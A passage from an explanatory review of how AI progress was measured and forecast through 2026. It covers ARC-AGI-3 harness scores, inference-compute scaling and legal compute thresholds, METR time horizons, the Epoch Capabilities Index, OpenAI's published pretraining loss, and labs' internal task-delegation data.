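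The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with human testers. Leading models scored below 1% at launch in March 2026.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the harness, the software that connects a model to the games, was lowering its models' scores. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest moves in long games, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old moves instead of deleting them, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI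 estimated that the average human tester would score 48%, so 100% is far above ordinary human performance.

ARC Prize defended its setup as a fair basis for comparison, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, because every company's model gets the same treatment. In September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for both setups, with the cost of each full run on the semi-private games:

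| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, harness adapted to OpenAI's models | Cost, standard | Cost, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

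The reasoning setting hardly affects the score with the adapted harness, but it matters a great deal with the standard one. More reasoning doesn't always help there, since Astra did better with none than with a little. With either harness, the run with the most reasoning was also the cheapest. More reasoning about each move can save money if it leads to fewer wasted moves. For o3, a higher score had meant a much higher bill, so forecasters can't assume that cost always changes in the same direction as scores rise.

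OpenAI announced a score of 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the same model scores 62.7% on the benchmark's standard harness. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on that harness, so readers who compared 7.8% with 99.9% could easily exaggerate the new model's progress. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an enormous gain for a few months.

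In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted harness and 70.3% with the standard one. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the perfect score alongside users' complaints about the model. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies. The adapted score is closer to what OpenAI's customers get, because ChatGPT and the company's coding tool also retain reasoning and summarize long conversations. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and points out that the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world problems.

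### How far extra thinking can go

Ord doubts that further gains from reasoning models will take only as much compute as past ones. He starts from o1's two graphs, in which a hundredfold increase in inference-time compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, but a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times more compute. A similar graph for o3 shows roughly the same rate, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

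Earlier studies suggest that increasing pretraining compute a hundredfold, about one GPT generation, improves a model as much as increasing inference-time compute a thousandfold. Toby Ord estimates that reinforcement learning compute would have to increase a millionfold for the same improvement. One reason, summarized in *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, is that reinforcement learning gives a model much less information per token than pretraining does.

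Scaling up reinforcement learning seemed to take little extra compute because developers had started with so little of it. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by about 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total 5.5-fold. xAI appeared to have reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps another jump or two before the gains that needed little extra compute ran out, which would leave longer thinking at inference time as the main way to turn compute into performance.

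A developer pays once to train a better model, but reasoning that is 30 times longer makes every answer about 30 times more expensive. Longer reasoning also limits how widely a company can deploy a new model. With the same chips, a model that needs 100 times more compute per task can do only 1% as many tasks at once.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this, including that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but disagrees about how long the cost burden lasts. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost fell by about two thirds in eight months. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score usually falls very roughly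 five- to tenfold a year, and Roodman and Bye's later estimate was higher. At a tenfold decline each year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI concedes that benchmarks may exaggerate the decline, since distilled models tend to do better on them than on other work.

It also considers the 10,000-fold figure weakly supported. Ord had to read slopes from a few points on graphs that OpenAI had first published without numbers on the compute axis. In a separate study at much smaller scale, one reinforcement learning method improved more than twice as fast with compute as another. A better method could therefore change the exchange rate Ord calculated from o1 and o3.

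The rapid progress of 2026 counts against Ord's argument if it is read as a forecast that capability would soon level off. It doesn't refute his cost calculation, because companies also spent more and improved their methods. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord allows that new kinds of scaling may keep taking over as old ones run out. Forecasters therefore have good reason to give two dates for a capability, one for when a model can first do the task at any price and one for when it becomes cheap enough for ordinary use.

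### Laws that count training compute

Governments had also adopted training compute as a proxy. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, until the Trump administration rescinded the order. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, combines the same compute threshold with a test of the company's revenue.

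These thresholds miss capability that comes from inference-time compute. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP when it uses 10,000 times more compute on a task. Few people could afford that for every question, but someone who wanted help with a weapon might need only a few answers. The gains from inference-time compute level off, so the example illustrates the risk but may not hold for every task.

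DeepSeek-R1 scores highly on mathematics, but training its base model took only about a third of the compute set as the EU threshold, and reinforcement learning added little more. Llama 3.1 405B, which had no comparable training in long reasoning, used almost four times the threshold.

Another weakness of the EU threshold is that a model that exceeds it requires oversight only once the developer puts the model on the European market. A company could therefore use a very capable model internally, for instance to train the next one, without regulators knowing much about it.

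Ord would still keep the training compute thresholds. They let regulators focus on a few models and leave the great majority of developers alone, and developers can estimate training compute before there is a model to test. The models with the most training compute also benefit from more inference compute, so the most capable ones will probably still exceed the thresholds. On this view, thresholds help regulators decide which models to examine more closely, but low training compute doesn't prove that a model is harmless.

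The code of practice for the EU law requires developers to take inference-time compute into account. Legislators could add a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to reason at length, although this would make the rules more complicated. They could also rely more on direct tests of dangerous capabilities. These tests would have to specify the harness and how much compute the model may use, because a model that fails in one attempt may succeed when given a thousand. The EU's AI Office can already classify a model by its capabilities, but California has no such option under SB 53.

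## 2025 to 2026: time horizons and combined indices replace single scores

Regulators who test models directly, instead of counting training compute, still have to deal with saturation. Benchmark scores also have no natural unit, so nobody can tell from a GPQA score of 60% which jobs a model could do or what score on another test would be equivalent. Since 2025, forecasters have increasingly relied on two measures meant to avoid these problems. METR converts test results into hours of human work, and Epoch AI combines results from dozens of tests into one score.

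### Human time as a measure of difficulty

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon. The models of early 2025 beat experts on many exams but could not reliably do low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance. METR thought the models usually had the skills for each step but went wrong when they had to string many steps together. If that is right, the time a person needs for a task should be a fair guide to how hard it is for a model.

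The first version had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest more than eight hours. METR timed people with the relevant expertise and used the average time of their successful attempts as the length of each task. The best models of the time almost always succeeded on tasks that take people less than four minutes, but they succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours.

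For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to these results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^b)

Task length is measured in human working time. The horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. The exponent b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

A five-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the model may finish or fail in a few minutes. Nearly all the tasks involve software and have a clear way to score the result, so the horizon does not mean that the model can do half of all five-hour jobs.

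### The same model at 50% and at 80%

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and b is 0.86. At an 80% success rate, the model succeeds four times for each failure, so (task length / 10)^0.86 has to equal one quarter. That gives

80% horizon = 10 / 4^(1/0.86) ≈ 2 hours

| Time the task takes a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 88% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
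| 10 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

All five rows describe the same model. Someone who can easily check the result and try again might give it ten-hour tasks, while someone who needs it to be right 99% of the time without checking could trust it only with three-minute tasks. The 99% figure is the least reliable because it depends on the exact shape of the curve far from the middle.

The gap in the example is realistic. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR figures in which GPT-5's horizon falls from 2 hours and 17 minutes to 25 minutes at an 80% success rate, and o3's falls from about an hour and a half to 20 minutes. From o3 to GPT-5, the longer horizon therefore grew by about half, but the 80% horizon grew by only a quarter, so a headline about time horizon growth should state the success rate.

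A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of that length may solve each task half the time, or it may always solve half of the tasks and never the others. With a reliable checker, repeated attempts would eventually solve all the tasks in the first case but wouldn't help in the second.

### The doubling time

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, they also said that growth might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but they based this on only six models.

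In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a revised set of 228 tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the estimate again, to 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9.

| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
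| January 2026, models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

November's figure falls between the two from January, so it supports the faster trend but not a further speed-up. The interval is also wide, since a doubling time of 4.9 months means growth of about fivefold a year and one of 2.1 months means about 50-fold.

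Part of the faster growth in January came from the new tasks. With these tasks added, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the models themselves had not changed. This made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. Horizons are therefore comparable only when they come from the same version of the test. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes when AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) appeared in early January, and 5 hours and 20 minutes by the end of the month.

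The human timings are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those timings included. If the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would lengthen horizons by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

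Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take 2 minutes, though the assumption held fairly well outside that range. Time horizon is therefore an uneven scale, and a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

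In METR's January estimates, GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes and GPT-4o of about 5, while Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, had one of an hour. The best models therefore crossed the easy stretch at about the time the trend steepened. The choice of tasks may explain some of the steepening, but it would be surprising if it explained all of it, because progress also sped up in that period on measures that don't use human time.

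### Running out of long tasks

METR measured task difficulty in hours partly to track models over many years, but it still needs tasks that the best models sometimes fail, and by early 2026 it had few left. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, called the test nearly saturated.

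The interval is so wide because the curve's midpoint depends on tasks longer than the horizon as well as shorter ones. The suite had 19 software tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably, so a few tasks determined where the curve crossed 50%. Many of the long tasks' lengths were also guesses, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite.

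Readers can tell that a benchmark is saturated when scores approach 100%, but a saturated time horizon still looks precise unless the interval is printed next to it. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 hours, which would have made it no better than its predecessor from two and a half months earlier, to 66 hours, a horizon about 12 times as long. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally but thought it was enough reason to abandon a weeks-old forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 as too low.

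METR can add longer tasks, but it's less clear what their length would measure. Debugging one failing test takes an hour and is hard to split up, because each action depends on the result of the last. A month-long project can usually be split into parts, several of which a team can work on at once. Cotra compares such projects to a school test of a hundred questions, which is really a hundred thirty-second tasks. If all long projects were like this, a model that could reliably do 80 hours of work could make progress on a project of any size, and longer horizons would no longer be meaningful. Cotra doubts that this is wholly true, because splitting up a six-month project precisely enough might itself take two months. Cotra's colleague Tom Cunningham suggested measuring how long a large team would need instead.

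How precisely a task is specified matters at least as much as its length. By early 2026, agents had already written a C compiler and a browser, though imperfectly, and Cotra thought their time horizon on projects with such exact requirements was over a hundred hours. The 12-hour figure applies to tasks with the looser instructions typical of METR's suite.

### Tasks that need judgment

For the November update, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones whose answers no program can check. In one, models had to design a new AI evaluation, which METR's researchers then graded. In another, they scored philosophical arguments.

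Models did worse at designing evaluations and scoring arguments than their software time horizons would suggest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models scored arguments less well than people did. But the same article reports that METR rated recent designs, such as those by Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two assessments of the designs are hard to reconcile. The ratings are probably the better guide for a forecaster because they show improvement over time.

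One likely reason for the gap is that developers use reinforcement learning to train models on problems with checkable answers, like most of METR's older tasks. OpenAI also reported lower performance on tasks its employees had assigned than on METR's original ones. A horizon measured on automatically scored software tasks can therefore double every few months while the ability to pick a good research question improves at a different rate. METR may not be able to measure that rate for a while. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, and grading them takes time from experts, who may disagree.

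### Joining tests that do not overlap

Epoch AI's answer to saturation was to keep all the old benchmarks and connect them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that every model has one capability and every benchmark one difficulty, both on the same scale, and that

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

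A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope is low for benchmarks with a broad mix of easy and hard questions, where scores rise gradually, and high for those whose questions are all about equally hard.

A made-up example with slopes of 1 shows how this connects models that never took the same test. Model A scores 50% on an easy test and model B scores 90% on it. On a hard test, B scores 10% and model C scores 50%. If the easy test has a difficulty of 0, A's capability is 0 and B's is 2.2, the log-odds of 90%. Since B scores 10% on the hard test, that test's difficulty is 2.2 above B's capability, or 4.4. C scores 50% on the hard test, so its capability is also 4.4, which is 4.4 units above A's. The formula then predicts that C would score about 99% on the easy test and A about 1% on the hard one. Without a model like B that took both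 tests, we could not compare A and C.

Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced them. The units are arbitrary, so they set WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For readability, the published index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

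The combined index doesn't use release dates or training compute. This is an advantage over measures that do, because a trend in its scores can't come from an assumption about how capability grows. The scores also agree fairly well with METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues used them to predict the logarithm of the horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks with enough data.

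Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of a single capability is false. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A model's index therefore depends on which tests are in the collection. For example, DeepSeek's smallest distilled model was strong mainly in mathematics, so its index would rise or fall with the share of mathematics tests.

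When every model scores near zero on a new test, the data can show that the test is hard but not how hard, and Ho and colleagues think they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests. Any errors or leaked questions in the underlying tests also carry over into the index. Combining tests avoids a ceiling only as long as people keep writing harder ones.

### The speed-up of 2024

Ho and colleagues fitted a single straight line to the best models' scores and found a rise of 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points on the published scale. Epoch AI later found that two lines fit better, with scores rising about 8 points a year until around April 2024 and about 15 a year after that. The faster rate continued for at least two years. The best score rose from 144.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026.

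The top score rose little for a long period before the break. GPT-4 scored 1.60 on Ho and colleagues' scale at its release in March 2023, and Claude 2.0, released four months later, scored 1.40. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024 with a score of 1.67, was the first of the well-known models they list to pass GPT-4. The top score had risen in a year by as much as the average trend would deliver in about seven weeks. A forecaster who looked at the best models in early 2024 had some reason to think progress was stalling, just before its pace roughly doubled.

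Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also tested whether knowing about a bend in the trend would have improved forecasts, since a bend is easy to see after the fact. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a certain date, measured how far each missed the scores of the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It did this for four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index of results on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code.

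On the first three, a single straight line did poorly. The best forecasts came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upward smoothly did nearly as well, but they give very different forecasts for later years. The check is therefore much stronger evidence that progress sped up than it is for any particular rate.

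WeirdML V2 showed no break in its trend, and a single line predicted it best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had probably not trained for. Its data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. Still, the exception fits a pattern, because the three measures that sped up lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best, while WeirdML V2 tests programming in a setting where recent training helps less.

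The fitted break in April 2024 may also come some months before its cause. OpenAI announced o1 only in September of that year. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper slope, two lines that have to meet will meet before the jump, because the steeper line starts too high and has to be extended backwards to reach the other.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that AI capability has no proper interval scale. On such a scale, each additional unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each additional degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. If a point on the ECI represents less improvement above 130 than below it, steady progress would look like acceleration. No statistical test on the index alone can rule this out. Time horizons and mathematics scores accelerate at about the same time, which makes this explanation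 less likely, but only slightly, since all three measures respond to the same kinds of task.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, the blogger Nostalgebraist broke the index's trend down by company. The 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models improved at their old pace until late 2025, then also began to improve about twice as fast. Because OpenAI had the industry's best score during its speed-up, one company's change of method looked like a change in the whole field.

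METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. It estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI's help with research probably caused much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's broader estimate of the speed-up ranges from about 1.3- to 3-fold. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic instead got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had got a year earlier. If so, the jump would happen once per company, and a forecaster should not expect it to repeat. Index scores alone can't show which explanation is right, because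 either cause would produce the same bend.

### When loss and the indices disagree

Until late 2026, outsiders could not compare these indices with pretraining loss because the leading companies kept their losses secret. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Each model was tested before post-training, on the same held-out code from OpenAI's own software. The paper argues that a model is above all a compressor of text, that most of its intelligence comes from learning to predict, and that developers should therefore compare their progress by perplexity.

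Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity therefore fell by about 2% a year at first and then by about 14% a year. At those rates, the loss falls more in nine months of 2026 than in the three years before.

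The ECI began rising faster in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In 2026 the loss broke from its trend, but neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the METR Capability Index (MCI), shows a break at that point.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which takes place after the stage at which OpenAI measured the loss. A forecaster who had only the loss would have expected the two models to be about equally capable.

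METR offered a possible explanation on December 5, in a research note by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, they think that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. The ECI and MCI let models use varying amounts of output, so both kinds of progress raise the scores, while loss reflects only prediction. OpenAI's models may have improved mostly in their use of tokens until 2025 and more in prediction after that. The index scores could then have kept rising at a steady rate even though the source of the gains changed.

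The first half of this explanation has good support. o1 and its successors gained a great deal from long chains of thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), who co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws, reports that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic raised the ECI substantially but hardly changed the loss. The second half is more of a guess. It requires gains from longer output to have slowed in 2026 about as fast as gains from pretraining picked up. METR publishes such notes with less review than its reports, and calls the explanation only a possibility.

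It also doesn't explain why the loss began to fall so fast. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. If gw is right, the fast fall made up for the flat period before it, and extrapolating it into 2027 would be a mistake. This is compatible with METR's explanation, which addresses why the break in the loss doesn't appear in the indices.

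Measurement may also explain part of the break. Techkoll reports that METR estimates the acceleration at four- to tenfold, depending on how one fits the trend. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and Mowshowitz mentions Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artifact. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the average loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the change would hide some progress in 2024 and make the early slope too flat, but it would not explain a steep fall two years later.

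The choice of test text could explain some of that fall. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, suggests that some gains in pretraining may come from working out how much code to include. Training on more code would lower the loss on OpenAI's code more than it would improve the model's other abilities. Raschka also wants to see the loss plotted against training compute instead of the date, which would help separate the effects of larger training runs from those of better methods.

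The indices also may not yet show a moderate speed-up in 2026, if there is one. Their margins of error are several points wide, and a few models released over less than a year may not be enough to reveal a change of slope. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.3 Codex a range of 153.7 to 159.7, which contains the best estimates for the records before and after it.

Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve on December 4. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept declining in the years when OpenAI's was flat. The two companies measured loss on different text, so these figures can't show which has the better base model.

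Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on loss, and not to cross any of them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in this one. As Lorica summarizes the objection, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, and GPT-4o and o3 show how much capability they could add that way without changing the loss.

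## 2026: evidence from revenue and from work inside the laboratories

Time horizons, combined indices and pretraining loss all come from tests that somebody designed. AI companies can also see how well their models do the work that their own staff give them, and in 2026 some of them began to publish figures. The advantage over a benchmark is that nobody chose these tasks because a program could score them. But the tasks aren't held constant, so the figures can change because staff give the models different work, even if the models stay the same.

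### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on November 18. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes the main result. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, coding agents succeeded without human help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

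A September report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), explains the basic method. An AI agent classifies whether other coding agents succeeded at the tasks that members of OpenAI's research organization gave them. OpenAI then sorts the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. All of these durations are estimates, whereas METR timed people on many of its tasks. OpenAI also leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain, which probably tilts the sample toward work that is easy to check. Benchmarks have the same bias to a greater degree. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the two reports' figures may not match exactly.

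OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so the rise doesn't measure capability alone. This could bias the success rate in either direction. Researchers who learn what agents are good at will assign them more of that work and write clearer requests, which raises the success rate even if the model stays the same. But researchers also assign harder work as they come to trust the agents, which lowers it. The September data showed researchers delegating more long and high-level tasks over the year, although high-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Grouping tasks by how long they would take a person removes only part of this effect, because two three-hour tasks can differ a lot in difficulty.

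Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of requests to watch training runs for problems, but on only 25% of requests to write code for running and serving models. An average over all tasks therefore depends on how many of each kind researchers requested. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarizes the second figure as a 75% failure rate. That rate is too high, because some of those tasks will have succeeded after a researcher stepped in. According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention.

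### Naam's comparison

The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these internal figures contradict the best-known forecasts. He compares time horizons at an 80% success rate. He estimates the benchmark horizons by converting models' ECI scores into METR horizons, which is possible because the two measures correlate fairly well. He then divides these estimates by the horizon in OpenAI's internal data, and by a similar figure that Google published for its own staff's work. He also divides the horizons in *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote in 2025, by the same two figures.

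| Source of the longer horizon | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's |
|---|---|---|
| ECI scores of the same models | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI scores of the best models on September 1 | 133 | 177 |

Dividing the last row's estimate of 26.7 hours by the ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

OpenAI's two published bands lead to a similar number. METR's formula for the chance of success has two unknowns, the horizon and the steepness of the curve, so two success rates are enough to solve it. Taking the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) gives

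| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Naam also argues that real-world ability is improving much more slowly than the forecasts assume. That seems right at 80% success, where the implied horizon grew by less than a third in seven months. But at 50% it grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time on its own tests is 3.6 months, with an interval that reaches 4.9, so the difference in pace is modest. The 80% figures are also less reliable, because they extend the curve from tasks of several hours down to a quarter of an hour. Naam's argument about the level of ability is therefore stronger than the one about its growth.

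### What the gap consists of

One of the three objections from critics that Naam lists is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. Converting it into hours adds error, and METR's own estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ranges from 5 to 66 hours. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is far beyond the range where METR has many tasks. Still, the error would have to be very large to produce a ratio of 33 by itself.

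Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could affect the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best models available from any company on September 1, but it can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which use comparable models. The choice of models alone accounts for a factor of about four between the first and last rows of the table. Naam says Anthropic has not released internal data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't calculate its ratio.

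If some requests are impossible, as the third objection holds, the measured horizon could be much too short. Suppose 15% of requests can't succeed, for instance because a researcher asks for the cause of a bug that isn't there. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent then has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. The model in the earlier example, with a 50% horizon of ten hours, has an 80% horizon of two hours but reaches 94% only on tasks of up to 24 minutes. Impossible requests would therefore make its measured 80% horizon five times too short. If a fifth of requests were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any length. The 15% is only an illustration, but success in OpenAI's October data falls more slowly with task length than it did for GPT-5 or o3 on METR's tests, as one would expect if many requests fail for reasons unrelated to length.

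The measured horizon also depends on what counts as success. A benchmark has to give complete instructions because the model can't ask questions. A researcher can type one vague line and correct the agent later, but the task then no longer counts as unaided. In March, agents succeeded unaided on 13% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. If more than half of all successes involved an intervention, the total success rate, aided or unaided, was above 26%, which would more than double the horizon by METR's formula. This estimate is rough because it mixes the two reports' methods and because some interventions may have been unnecessary.

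The rest of the gap comes from the tasks themselves, where task mix and ability are hard to separate. Naam argues that offline tests with automatic scoring favor clear-cut tasks over messy real work, even in computer science. Kinniment and colleagues observe that results on METR's costlier tasks come closer to OpenAI's figures, which supports this. But coping with unclear goals and unfamiliar code is also an ability, and researchers need it. A model that does well only on tasks that someone has tidied up is less capable than its horizon suggests, at least for forecasting when it could work unsupervised.

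The two figures measure different things, and impossible requests and strict scoring could explain a good part of the 33-fold difference, so the ratio doesn't mean that METR's horizons are 33 times too long. But the comparison does show that a 27-hour horizon doesn't justify leaving an agent unsupervised on a task of that length.

### How fast is research at Anthropic speeding up?

METR had much more access to internal evidence for its November 5 assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

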